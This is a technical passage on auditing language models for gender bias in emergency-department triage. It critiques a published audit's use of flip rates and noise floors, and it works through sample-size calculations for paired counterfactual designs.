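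Young and Matthews have this problem when they compare their results with earlier work. They call their ratios substantially larger than the roughly 2% effect that Guerra-Adames and colleagues found, but that effect is a net difference in percentage points. The net difference in the earlier study's records from the same Boston hospital was 2.2 points, which is between Gemini's 1.7 and DeepSeek's 4.4. Converted to ratios, the earlier study's results are about 1.2 for the Boston records and 1.3 for the French ones, so the French records have the higher ratio but half the net difference.

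These signed differences include every change of level. For assignments to level 1 or 2 alone, Young and Matthews report a gap between women and men of 2.4 points for DeepSeek and 2.1 for Gemini. Before the study, they had set the limit for an acceptable gap at 5 points, so both models were within it on this measure.

### The blind prompt as a noise floor

For the blind prompt, Young and Matthews deleted the whole line with the patient's name, age and gender and replaced any remaining gendered pronouns with "they" or "their". The two versions of a vignette differed in nothing else, so these changes made them identical. In the paper's example, Keisha, a 59-year-old woman, and DeShawn, a 59-year-old man, both have abdominal pain and rapid breathing, and they share one blinded text.

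A flip under the blind prompt is therefore a difference between two runs of an identical prompt, so the blind flip rate is a noise floor. Young and Matthews instead treat blinding as a way to reduce bias and the flip rate as a measure of how well it worked. But their description of the texts implies that no gender effect can contribute to the blind flip rate.

| Model | Flip rate, gender shown | Flip rate, blind | Ratio, blind (95% interval) |
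|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.22 (0.71 to 2.20) |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.99 (0.82 to 1.18) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.13) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.93 (0.84 to 1.04) |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.99 (0.94 to 1.04) |

The blind ratios support this interpretation. All five intervals include 1, as they should if "woman" and "man" are only labels on identical texts.

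When DeepSeek could see gender, the ratio rose from 1.00 to 2.15, but the flip rate barely changed, from 11.9% to 12.0% of pairs. Gender would seem to make no difference if we looked only at the flip rate. The small change in flip rate fits the relation derived in the previous section, in which an effect adds only its square to the flip rate.

It also changes the meaning of the results for Mistral and Nemotron. Young and Matthews report that blinding made both models worse, because their flip rates rose. That rise can't reflect greater sensitivity to gender, since the blinded text doesn't mention it. Nemotron's answers became less repeatable without the patient's age and gender, and its agreement with the nurses' levels also fell sharply.

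The main limit of this reading is that the floor under the blind prompt can differ from the floor under the baseline prompt, which shows age and gender. The expected flip rate can't be lower than the floor, so Nemotron's floor under the baseline prompt must be about 44% or less, well below its 63.5% under the blind prompt.

The blind floors are surprisingly high for temperature 0. In the hosted test by Bellibatlu and colleagues, only 2.3% of pairs of yes-or-no decisions differed at that setting. Five triage levels leave more room for disagreement than two answers, but that alone is unlikely to explain a rate of 63.5%. The services may have handled the temperature setting differently, or changed something between the two runs. The blinding software may also have missed an occasional gendered word, although the balanced ratios suggest that any missed words had little effect.

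### A fixed threshold and a single retest

Before the study, Young and Matthews decided to attribute flip rates below 5% to random variation and to treat rates above 15% as systematic bias. All five models had flip rates above 5%, and Young and Matthews concluded that all five respond systematically to gender.

No single flip-rate threshold suits all five models, because their blind floors differ too much. A limit of 5% is ten times too high for Gemini, about right for GPT-4.1 Nano and far too low for the other three. Only Gemini and GPT-4.1 Nano flipped clearly more often with gender shown than without it. DeepSeek's signed difference shows that it does respond to gender, but its flip rate would have exceeded 5% even if it did not.

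The researchers checked Gemini's run-to-run variation directly by sending 500 vignettes twice through OpenRouter at temperature 0. Of the 499 valid pairs, 2 differed (0.4%, interval 0.05% to 1.4%), both between levels 3 and 4. In one passage they say that this check validates all the observed effects as responses to the input. Elsewhere they more cautiously note that the main Gemini runs used Ollama Cloud, describe the estimate only as well below 5%, and leave retests on Ollama Cloud and retests of the other four models to future work.

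The blind prompt already provides the missing measurement for Gemini on Ollama Cloud, which is 0.5% on 9,346 pairs and agrees with the retest. It also shows that 0.4% would be a poor floor for DeepSeek, Mistral or Nemotron. By November 2026, Young and Matthews had adopted the view, in their study of pain treatment, that an auditor must measure the floor before interpreting a counterfactual difference as bias.

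### Sham changes

A model's answers vary from run to run, and they may also change after any small edit, whatever the edit means. A sham change tests for the second effect by altering the wording but not the patient's group or clinical condition. If it flips as many answers as a gender swap, the flip rate is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, and rewording one sentence changed 14.1%. They also tested four kinds of edit, including gender swaps, on three triage questions and two Llama models. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit changed the answers more than re-running an unchanged prompt did. The edit also had more effect than a paraphrase of matched length in only two of those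 14. Measuring the noise floor was therefore not enough to isolate the effect of the edit.

The length of a sham change can affect the flip rate. On one question in that study, the rate rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrases grew from 5% to 60% of the text. A paraphrase that accidentally makes a symptom sound milder also raises the baseline and can hide a real effect of gender. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) instead uses random word substitutions, which are even more likely to change the meaning, with 20 per vignette and the same fixed 5% threshold. A vignette counts as a "win" if the targeted swap changes the decision more often than the random edits do, and a win rate above 55% counts as systematic bias. A vignette that did not flip cannot be a win, so the win rate cannot exceed the flip rate, and the criterion would miss every baseline result in the *EQUITRIAGE* audit.

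An edit can also push answers in one direction regardless of the patient's group. Guerra-Adames and colleagues had a language model rewrite the gendered words in French triage notes. When they left the separate sex field unchanged, the predicted level became more urgent on balance, by 10.3 points for men rewritten as women and by 12.3 points for women rewritten as men. The rewriting itself, or the mismatch between note and sex field, must have caused most of this. An auditor who only turned men into women would have concluded that the model strongly favours women. Using both directions makes the two shifts nearly cancel.

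Young and Matthews ran a sham change of their own, though they present it as a test of the effect of names. They replaced each name with another from the same pool, such as Keisha with Aaliyah in the pool of Black women's names. They ran all the DeepSeek comparisons on the same service.

| Change to the original vignette, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Flip rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Name only, same gender and race | 9.9% | 1.02 |
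| Gender only, same name | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name and gender | 12.0% | 2.15 |

Replacing one woman's name with another's produced more than four-fifths as many flips as changing the patient's gender and name together, but the flips leaned in one direction only when the gender changed. The name-only swap also gives a better estimate of DeepSeek's floor under the baseline prompt, which is probably no higher than 9.9%. If so, the gender swap raised the flip rate by at least two percentage points, which the comparison with the blind prompt did not show.

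Young and Matthews conclude that names have no directional effect in DeepSeek. Swapping names within one gender cannot show this, because it never compares a woman's name with a man's. Changing gender alone gives a signed difference of −2.4 points, compared with −4.4 when the name changes too. The gendered name may add to the effect, or changing gender alone may weaken it by creating unlikely combinations such as "Keisha, 59-year-old male".

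### When the server changes too

In the same experiments, changing name and gender together unexpectedly flipped fewer of Gemini's answers (11.7%) than changing only the name (18.5%), changing only the gender (19.2%), or removing both while keeping the age (18.0%). Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name reinforces the patient's gender and makes the model's answers more stable.

A difference between hosting services is a simpler explanation. The original vignettes and the combined swap ran on Ollama Cloud, but the other three conditions ran on OpenRouter and were compared with the original answers from Ollama Cloud. Any difference between the services therefore added to those three flip rates. It probably accounts for most of each rate, since the three are within 1.2 points of each other even though the edits were quite different.

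Other evidence suggests such an effect is plausible. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing only the software that ran a model moved its benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. In their pain study, Young and Matthews ran the same Gemma model locally and through a hosted service, and the share of high-dose opioid recommendations differed by about 25 points. Numeric precision and the prompt template also differed, so either of these, as well as the software, could have contributed to the gap.

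Gemini's 18.5% therefore cannot serve as the sham baseline for its 11.7%. A valid baseline would require running the name-only swap on Ollama Cloud. Comparing the OpenRouter answers to the 500 retest vignettes with the original Ollama Cloud answers could show the size of the server effect, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

A different mismatch undermines Young and Matthews's conclusion about age. For DeepSeek, they found a ratio of 1.25 when they removed name and gender information but kept age, and 1.00 under the full blind prompt, which also removes age. They attribute the difference to age. But the 1.25 comes from comparing a text without gender to an original that still shows it, while the 1.00 comes from comparing two identical texts. If they had compared two copies with age kept and gender removed, those would also have been identical, and the expected ratio would again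 have been 1.

### Prompts for reasoning and for fairness

Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the flip rate to between 47% and 64% in every model except Gemini. Young and Matthews conclude that explicit reasoning amplifies sensitivity to gender. They did not run a blind version of this prompt, so the extra flips could be noise, especially since longer answers give two runs more chances to diverge. Signed differences are more informative than flip rates here.

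| Model | Baseline | Step by step | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −4.4 | −8.6 | −4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.7 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | −0.5 | +3.5 | +4.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | +0.5 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | +1.8 | +3.4 | +1.0 |

DeepSeek's ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35 with step-by-step reasoning, but the model flipped in 57.5% of pairs and its signed difference nearly doubled. The gap between women and men in level 1 or 2 assignments also rose, from 2.4 to 7.5 points. Gemini's difference disappeared because it assigned level 1 to 93% of patients, which left almost no room for the two versions to differ.

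The fairness prompt reduced Gemini's difference by about two-thirds without changing its flip rate or its agreement with the nurses. In GPT-4.1 Nano, the same prompt turned a difference too small to distinguish from zero into one of about four points against men. Young and Matthews suggest that such instructions may draw a model's attention to demographic details. They did not test this explanation, but the result shows that an auditor has to test the exact prompt a hospital will use.

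### Differences by complaint and by patient

DeepSeek's most uneven split was for chest pain, with 91 flips against women and 10 against men. These account for about 9% of its flips but about 20% of its net difference. Because there were only 10 flips against men, the interval for the ratio of 9.1 is wide, roughly 5 to 17. Even so, the imbalance is far too strong to result from choosing the most extreme of 40 combinations of model and complaint.

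The next highest ratios for DeepSeek were 3.9 for neurological complaints and 2.4 for abdominal pain. Gemini's highest ratio was also for chest pain, at 4.8. The paper had also predicted large differences for psychiatric complaints, but the ratios were only 1.2 for Gemini and 1.5 for DeepSeek. The other three models had no consistent pattern by complaint. A single overall ratio therefore depends on both the model and the mix of cases.

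Gemini's ratio was 1.34 overall, but it also rose with age, from 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 to 1.66 for those aged 45 to 64 and 2.13 for older patients. Young and Matthews point out that this is the opposite of a known pattern in heart attack care, where younger women have the largest excess mortality relative to men.

The evidence that the gender disparity varies by race is weaker. DeepSeek's ratio ranged from 1.92 for Black patients to 2.79 for Hispanic patients, and the paper describes the disadvantage to women as most pronounced among Hispanic and Asian patients. It gives no intervals for these ratios. If Hispanic patients were as common in the sample as in the hospital's visits, about 8%, their ratio is based on just over 100 flips and has an interval of roughly 1.8 to 4.3, which includes the overall ratio of 2.15.

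Across severity levels, Gemini's ratio was highest, at 2.03, among patients the nurses had assigned to level 1. Guerra-Adames and colleagues found a negligible effect in the most critical cases, but the two results may not conflict. Gemini used level 1 for only 1.6% of vignettes, compared with 16.8% in the records, and put most of the nurses' level 1 patients in level 2. Cases that were clear to the nurses may therefore have been borderline for Gemini. An auditor looking for vignettes that can reveal a threshold shift has to check where the model's own answers vary, since the recorded level may not show this.

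### Good calibration despite directional flips

Young and Matthews also tested calibration by gender, meaning whether women and men with the same level went on to need hospital care at the same rate. For each vignette, they looked up whether the hospital had admitted or transferred the patient, or the patient had died there. They then found the largest gap in these rates between women and men at any level, and considered anything under 3 points acceptable.

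All five models passed the calibration check. DeepSeek, which had by far the most directional flips, tied with Gemini for the smallest calibration gap, 1.3 points. Of the patients DeepSeek placed in level 2, 58% of the women and 57% of the men needed hospital care. In level 3, 43% of both did. Young and Matthews conclude that a calibration check alone would miss DeepSeek's bias.

The threshold model explains how this can happen. If the thresholds are the invented 50 for men and 52 for women, and a patient's chance of admission in percent equals their severity, then patients who get the urgent level have an average severity of 74.5 for men and 75.5 for women. Among the rest, the averages are 25.5 for men and 26.5 for women. Calibration differs by one point between men and women among both urgent and non-urgent patients, even though a woman at severity 50 is 12 percentage points less likely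 than an equally sick man to get the urgent level. Most patients are far from the threshold and dilute the difference. The thresholds would have to differ by about six points before the calibration gap reached the 3-point limit.

In real records, differences in how severity is distributed may also widen the calibration gap or hide it. This is the infra-marginality problem that motivated the threshold test for police searches. *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness* (2023) includes a simulation in which ordinary calibration fails to detect unfairness, and notes that comparing outcomes near the decision threshold can detect biased decisions.

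The small gaps in the *EQUITRIAGE* audit may have another cause. The paper does not make clear whether its calibration analysis included the gender-swapped copies, each of which has the same outcome as the real patient it was copied from. If it did, the women and men compared were almost entirely the same patients, and their admission rates had to match wherever both versions received the same triage level.

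## Sample size for a two-point threshold shift: a worked design

An auditor can calculate in advance how many pairs an audit needs. The audit in this example is designed to detect a threshold that is two points higher for women than for men on a severity scale from 0 to 100. The decision is again whether the model assigns ESI level 1 or 2.

### From severity to decision rates

The calculation is simpler in log-odds than in percentages. If the model grants a decision with probability p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 95% has 2.94. In the threshold model, the probability follows an S-shaped curve as severity increases, but the log-odds rise linearly.

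Suppose they rise by 0.1 per point. This is a flatter curve than the one in the first section's table, which rose by 0.25 per point. A two-point shift then lowers the woman's log-odds by 0.2 on every vignette. If L is the man's log-odds, the woman's decision rate is

1 / (1 + e^(−(L − 0.2)))

At the man's threshold, L is 0 and his rate is 50%. The woman's rate is 1/(1 + e^0.2), or 45.0%, which is five percentage points lower. On a vignette where the man gets the decision 95% of the time, her rate is 94.0%, which is one point lower.

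| Severity above the man's threshold | Man's rate | Woman's rate | Difference, points | Man's noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45.0% | 5.0 | 50% |
| 14 | 80% | 76.6% | 3.4 | 32% |
| 22 | 90% | 88.1% | 1.9 | 18% |
| 29 | 95% | 94.0% | 1.0 | 9.5% |
| 46 | 99% | 98.8% | 0.2 | 2.0% |

The last two columns fall together because, for a small shift, the difference is roughly the log-odds shift times p(1 − p), and the noise floor is 2p(1 − p). The difference on any vignette is therefore about half the log-odds shift times the floor.

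### Pairs needed for the signed test

Suppose the auditor runs each version of n vignettes once. Let D be the expected flip rate, also called the discordance rate, and let δ be the absolute value of the true signed difference. When δ is small, the standard error of the estimated difference is close to √(D/n).

A result is significant at the 5% level if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true difference, and 80% of them exceed a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, the true difference must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, standard errors from zero:

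δ = 2.80 √(D/n), which gives n = 7.85 D/δ²

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies the same formula to a comparison of two methods for answering questions about videos. The methods disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, so the study could detect a difference of 8.3 points.

In the triage design, both D and δ depend on the noise floor. Write f for the average floor and λ for the log-odds shift. The discordance rate is close to f, because a small effect adds only its square. The signed difference is about λf/2. Substituting both gives

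n = 7.85 f/(λf/2)² = 31.4/(λ²f)

The audit needs about 9,000 pairs to detect an expected difference of 0.87 points if λ is 0.2 and the floor is 0.087, the pooled value for the primary model in the noise-floor study. If every vignette is at the threshold, the floor rises to 0.5, the expected difference rises to 5 points, and 1,600 pairs are enough.

A noisier set of vignettes needs fewer pairs because more of its pairs are discordant, and a uniform log-odds shift affects every discordant pair equally. The odds that a discordant pair goes against the woman are e^0.2 to 1, a split of 55 to 45, whether the vignette is contested or nearly settled. Distinguishing that split from an even one takes about 785 discordant pairs. Half of all pairs are discordant at a floor of 0.5, compared with fewer than one in eleven at a floor of 0.087.

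Small audits fall far short of this number. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for fairness, calculates that about 30 discordant pairs can reveal a 75:25 split. Bellibatlu and colleagues use an illustrative target of 25 discordant pairs, which requires 289 vignettes at a floor of 0.087, and warn that this is not a power calculation. With 25 discordant pairs and a true split of 55:45, the McNemar test would be significant in only about 7% of audits.

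The formula for 9,000 pairs rests on several assumptions:

- The log-odds shift is the same on every vignette.
- The two runs in a pair are independent, so they do not share a random seed.
- Each vignette is a separate clinical case.
- The audit's vignettes have the same average floor as the pilot's. The 95% interval for the 0.087 translates into anything from 6,700 to 14,000 pairs.
- The log-odds rise by 0.1 per point of severity. If they rise by 0.05, two points of severity are worth only 0.1 in log-odds, and the audit needs 36,000 pairs.

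How noise affects sample size also depends on what the auditor holds fixed. A higher floor reduces the number of pairs needed to detect a given threshold shift, but it increases the number needed to detect a given difference in percentage points, because D rises while δ stays the same.

The simulated audits by Bellibatlu and colleagues can be used to check the general formula. Their capped 10-point shift averaged about 7 points. For a shift of that size, the formula predicts 93% power with 300 vignettes, 52% with 100 and 12% with 16. The simulated power was 94%, 44% and 0.4%, respectively. The formula overestimates power for small audits because the exact McNemar test cannot reach significance with fewer than six discordant pairs, and 16 vignettes yielded about two.

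An auditor who wants to show that the shift is absent needs slightly more pairs. If the true difference is zero and the equivalence margin is m, each of the two one-sided tests requires 1.64 standard errors for significance. For both tests to succeed in 80% of audits, each must succeed in 90%, which adds 1.28 standard errors. The audit therefore needs n = 8.56 D/m² pairs, or about 9,800 for a margin of 0.87 points. Testing several groups at a stricter significance level raises both this requirement and the one for detecting a shift.

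### What changes at temperature 0

If a model always repeats its answer at temperature 0, the floor f is zero and 31.4/(λ²f) is undefined. A threshold shift still flips the vignettes whose severity lies between the man's threshold and the woman's. If severities are spread evenly from 0 to 100, 2% of vignettes lie in that gap, and all of them flip against the woman. D and δ are then both 0.02, and the general formula gives about 390 pairs.

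Audits of real models need more pairs than this, because even at temperature 0 the models' answers also change with trivial changes in wording, as the name-only swap in the *EQUITRIAGE* audit suggested. These flips raise D without raising δ. If they occur in 10% of pairs, D is about 0.12 and the audit needs roughly 2,400 pairs. An auditor working at temperature 0 should therefore estimate the discordance rate D from a sham change and use n = 7.85 D/δ² directly.

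Lowering the temperature can remove sampling noise without reducing the total variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. When answers are sampled, the variance of a single score is 1/12 from differences between questions plus 1/6 from the random draws. At temperature 0 the second part disappears, but the first grows to 1/4, so the total is unchanged. Averaging repeated runs would have reduced the sampling part, but it has no effect at temperature 0 because every run gives the same answer.

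### Pairs needed for a flip count

A flip count needs a far larger sample than the signed test. Suppose women's decision rates are 5 points lower on every vignette and the average floor is 0.087. The expected flip rate is then 0.087 + 0.05² = 0.0895, and the signed test needs 7.85 × 0.0895/0.05², or about 280 pairs.

An auditor who compares the flip rate with the floor has to detect an excess of only 0.0025. The variance of a share r estimated from n pairs is r(1 − r)/n, and the auditor has to estimate both shares:

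n = 7.85 × (0.0895 × 0.9105 + 0.087 × 0.913)/0.0025² ≈ 200,000

The flip count needs 200,000 counterfactual pairs, and as many pairs of unchanged re-runs to measure the floor. Even an auditor who already knew the floor exactly would need 100,000 pairs. Halving the effect multiplies the number of pairs the signed test needs by four and the number the flip count needs by about sixteen. For the two-point threshold shift, the flip count would need more than six million pairs.

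The signed test has a smaller advantage over the flip count when an effect is concentrated in a few vignettes. A 50-point difference on a tenth of the vignettes also averages 5 points, but it raises the flip rate by 2.5 points. The flip count then needs about 2,200 pairs, and the signed test needs about 350.

Flip counts can also mislead when a case has more than two versions, because more runs have more chances to disagree. *AgentFairBench* (2026) writes each profile in six versions, one for each combination of race and gender it covers. Its first release led with the share of profiles on which the six decisions were not unanimous. Even with no demographic effect, if each run departs from the usual answer 4.6% of the time, two runs differ in 8.7% of cases and six runs fail to agree in 24%. The benchmark now gives priority to the pairwise rate.

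### More vignettes or more runs

An auditor with a fixed number of model responses can use them to add vignettes or to repeat runs of the same ones. Suppose the audit has V vignettes and runs each version of a vignette R times. For each vignette, the auditor averages the decisions for each version and subtracts one average from the other.

If p and q are the decision rates of the two versions, the random draws give this difference a variance of [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/R. The numerator is the average of the two versions' noise floors. The true effect also varies from vignette to vignette, and its variance is τ². Over V independent vignettes, the variance of the overall estimate is

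(τ² + f/R)/V

More runs reduce only the second term, while more vignettes reduce both. Miller derives the same structure for comparing two models on a set of questions. The minimum detectable difference is 2.80 times the square root of the variance.

The next table gives minimum detectable differences, in percentage points, for three ways of dividing 10,000 responses per version, with a floor of 0.087. The effect spread, τ, is the standard deviation of the true effect across vignettes.

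| Vignettes | Runs per version | Spread of 2 points | Spread of 5 points | Spread of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 2.92 |

A uniform two-point threshold shift produces a spread of no more than about 2 points, because its effect on any vignette lies between 0 and 5. The middle column assumes a spread of 5 points, to allow for some complaints or phrasings that provoke a larger response than others. The estimates in *Audits as Evidence* (2019) imply a larger spread for human employers, about 10 points around an average gap of 2.4. Callback probabilities had a variance across jobs of 0.095 for white applicants and 0.084 for Black applicants, with a covariance of 0.084, so the variance of the gap is 0.095 + 0.084 − 2 × 0.084, or 0.011. No comparable estimate is available here for triage models,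 but the auditor can get one from a pilot with several runs per version by subtracting f/R from the variance of the vignette-level differences.

For a given number of responses, new vignettes therefore always improve precision more than repeated responses to the same ones. In an example from Miller, with 198 questions and one answer each from two models, the minimum detectable difference is 13.2 points. Ten answers to each question reduce it to 7.5. By the same formula, one answer to each of 1,980 different questions would reduce it to 4.2.

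However, vignettes cost more than responses because a clinician has to write or check each one. A hospital may also have only a few hundred suitable records. The table below shows what is needed to detect the 0.87-point difference with an effect spread of 5 points, at invented prices of $20 per vignette and one cent per response.

| Runs per version | Vignettes needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
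| 1 | 9,300 | $186,000 |
| 10 | 1,160 | $23,000 |
| 100 | 350 | $7,700 |

If C is the cost of a vignette and c the cost of running both versions once, the number of runs that minimizes total cost is √(fC/(τ²c)). Here it is 187, though this saves little compared with 100 runs. Once the number of runs R exceeds f/τ², about 35 in this example, the spread of effects across vignettes contributes more variance than the random draws do, and further runs help little. The design needs at least about 260 vignettes, however many runs are used. When vignettes cost nothing, as is nearly true for an auditor with 400,000 hospital records, one run per version is best.

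Repeated runs are also useful when the auditor is asking about a fixed set of cases. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish a model's accuracy on a particular benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of questions it represents. NIST advises evaluators to state which they mean, because the uncertainty differs. In an audit of a fixed set, the τ² term drops out, and a hundred runs of 100 vignettes are as informative as one run of 10,000, but the result describes only those 100 vignettes. Repeated runs are also needed to find effects that cancel out across vignettes.

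### Clustering and the design effect

Survey statisticians express the same trade-off as a *design effect*, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an average. For m observations per cluster it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies it to repeated runs of coding tasks. With an effect spread of 5 points and a floor of 0.087, ρ is 0.0025/0.0895, or 0.028. Ten runs on each of 1,000 vignettes have a design effect of 1.25 and are worth about 8,000 independent pairs. A hundred runs on each of 100 vignettes are worth about 2,700.

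The correlation in this formula must be the within-vignette correlation of the paired differences, which is much lower than that of the decisions themselves. In the noise-floor study, about 69% of the variance in hospital admission decisions lay between vignettes. Most of that variance reflects how ill the patients are, which is the same for both versions of a vignette and cancels in the difference. An auditor who used 0.69 for ten runs would calculate a design effect of 7.2 and wrongly conclude that repeated runs added almost no information.

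Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) used the formula cautiously in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, a large audit for which they sent four fictitious résumés to each of 9,220 job advertisements. Lacking pilot data, they assumed an intraclass correlation of 0.30 in callbacks, which gives a design effect of 1 + 3 × 0.30, or 1.9. They calculated that they needed 10,612 applications, and they sent 36,880. They probably needed even fewer than they calculated, because their main analysis compares applicants to the same advertisement, which largely cancels out differences in how readily employers call people back. Even with the surplus, they make no claim about power for their tests of whether a credential narrows the gap more in some jobs than in others.

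Clusters can also form above the level of the vignette. An auditor who needs 9,000 cases might write 300 clinical stories and use software to produce 30 variants of each by altering ages, vital signs and phrasing. If the paired differences have an intraclass correlation of 0.02 within a story, the design effect is 1.58, and the audit needs about 14,000 variants. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses six paraphrases of most questions and, for the same reason, treats the question as the independent unit.

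Clustered standard errors apply the correction after the data are collected. Each variant's deviation is its difference minus the overall average difference, and each story's total is the sum of its variants' deviations. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared totals, divided by the number of variants. If deviations within a story tend to have the same sign, the totals are large and so is the standard error. If they are unrelated, the result is close to that of the ordinary formula.

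Miller measured the size of the correction on tests given to Anthropic's models. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. It was almost twice the ordinary one on mathematics problems translated into several languages, and 10% larger than the ordinary one on another reading test with three or four questions per passage.

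Field experiments face the same limits. *The Essential Role of Pair Matching in Cluster-Randomized Experiments* (2009) drew on an evaluation of Mexico's public health insurance and found that beyond about 50 people per cluster, adding pairs of clusters raised power more than adding people to existing clusters.

### Vignettes graded in severity

The designs so far measure a difference in decision rates and infer a threshold shift from it. An auditor can estimate the shift itself by writing each clinical story at several known severities. A chest-pain story might range from brief discomfort with normal vital signs to crushing pain with a heart rate of 120. The auditor then fits a logistic regression,

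log-odds of the decision = a + b × severity − λ × (1 if the patient is a woman)

and the shift in severity points is λ/b. A result in severity points is easier to compare across models than a difference in rates, which depends on how many of the vignettes were contested.

Fitting the curve does not by itself reduce the number of pairs needed. With one run per version, the variance of the estimated λ is about 4/(nf), and setting λ equal to 2.80 standard errors again gives n = 31.4/(λ²f). Choosing severities close to the model's threshold reduces n, but the auditor may not know the threshold in advance. The next table gives the number of pairs needed to detect the two-point shift when the threshold is 50, 70 or 90.

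| Severities of the vignettes | Threshold at 50 | Threshold at 70 | Threshold at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 50 | 1,600 | 3,700 | 22,000 |
| Evenly from 30 to 70 | 2,100 | 3,300 | 13,000 |
| Evenly from 0 to 100 | 4,000 | 4,100 | 5,400 |

Placing every vignette at 50 is the best design if the guessed threshold is right, but it works very badly if the guess is far off. Spreading the vignettes evenly needs a sample more than twice as large when the guess is right, but a wrong guess barely affects it. A sensible compromise is to run a small pilot over the whole scale and then concentrate the main audit around the threshold it finds. The pilot's runs should not count towards the final result. If the auditor selects vignettes because the man's runs split evenly, some of those splits will be due to luck, and reusing those runs biases the comparison with the woman's runs.

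Graded vignettes require a severity scale that the model's decisions follow. The model may decide a case that a clinician rates 60 as if it were a 40, and the threshold may differ between stories. Pooling stories with different thresholds makes the fitted curve flatter than any single story's. This shrinks b and λ by about the same factor, so their ratio is still a reasonable estimate of the shift. The standard errors also have to account for clustering among versions of the same story.

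The design is especially useful at temperature 0. If the model's answer changes only once as a story grows more severe, the auditor can find the switching point for each version by repeatedly halving the interval, which takes seven runs on a scale of 100 one-point steps. The auditor then calculates the difference between the woman's switching point and the man's for each story. If those differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting an average difference of 2 points takes 7.85 × 10²/2², or about 200 stories and 2,700 responses. The method fails if the model's answers go back and forth as severity rises, so the auditor would have to test for this with extra runs.

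### Token probabilities

Some models output the probability of each candidate for the next token. If the prompt makes the model give its triage level as the first token, the auditor can add the probabilities of levels 1 and 2 to get the decision rate without sampling. This removes the f/R term from the variance, leaving τ²/V. With an effect spread of 5 points, detecting the two-point shift then requires about 260 vignettes, the same as with unlimited repeated runs, instead of 9,300.

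Measuring the shift in log-odds can further reduce the number of vignettes needed. On a vignette with a 95% decision rate, a two-point shift changes that rate by only one percentage point, but it changes the log-odds by 0.2, as it does on every vignette. Uncontested vignettes are therefore as informative as contested ones. If the log-odds difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 across vignettes (an invented figure), the audit needs 7.85 × 0.5²/0.2², or about 50 vignettes. However, the average log-odds difference gives full weight to shifts on vignettes where no decision would change, so an auditor should also report the difference in decision rates.

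Miller recommends using token probabilities wherever they are available, but only for tests without written reasoning. When a model reasons first, the probability of its final answer depends on the reasoning it wrote in that run, so the auditor still has to sample. Many hosted services do not return token probabilities, or return them only for the few most likely tokens. If the hospital's system samples at a temperature other than 1, the auditor also has to recalculate the probabilities for that temperature.

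### Power calculations in published audits

Methods for planning paired audits predate language models. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016), in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, worked out sample sizes for the McNemar test using data from an audit of how misdemeanor arrest records affect job applicants. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) applied such calculations to comparisons of language models. The versions it discusses require the share of discordant pairs and the odds that those pairs favor one side, which are f and e^λ in the triage design. Miller later combined power analysis with clustered errors and repeated sampling in a framework for evaluating language models.

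Software now does most of the arithmetic, but auditors have to check which formula it uses. The *evalci* package (Chandrahas, 2026) includes McNemar tests, a cluster bootstrap and corrections for multiple comparisons. Its quick power formula is for two independent samples. If half of all vignettes get the decision, that formula gives a sample size of 52,000 vignettes for the 0.87-point difference, almost six times the paired figure. The package also has a simulation option that allows for correlation between the two sets of answers. No simple formula is adequate for graded vignettes with several stories and repeated runs. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) recommends simulating such data many times, fitting the planned regression to each simulated audit and counting how often it finds the effect.

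Ahmed and Sadka appear to have used the formula for unrelated samples in *Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral*. They tested the Mistral 7B model on 1,272 medical exam questions and on versions of 1,129 of them that changed the patient's gender, race or age. Accuracy was 42.7% on the originals and between 38.7% and 40.6% on the altered versions. They reported a minimum detectable difference of 5.7 points, which matches that formula. They noted that all the observed differences were smaller and concluded that the model was demographically stable.

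A difference smaller than the minimum detectable difference may still be real. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* points out that such effects are more often missed than found. With the standard error implied by the 5.7-point minimum, a true difference of 2 points would be significant in only about one audit in six. Showing stability would have required an equivalence test. The interval for the age comparison ran from −8 points to almost zero, which is far too wide to pass such a test with any margin the researchers would call low bias.

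Pairing might have made the audit much more sensitive. In a separate analysis of matched questions, changing the gender altered whether the answer was correct in only 2 of 1,129 cases. With so few unrelated flips, a McNemar test could have detected a one-sided effect of less than one point. This is only a rough indication because the two analyses probably come from different runs, since the matched one has 330 correct answers to the original questions and the main one has 543.

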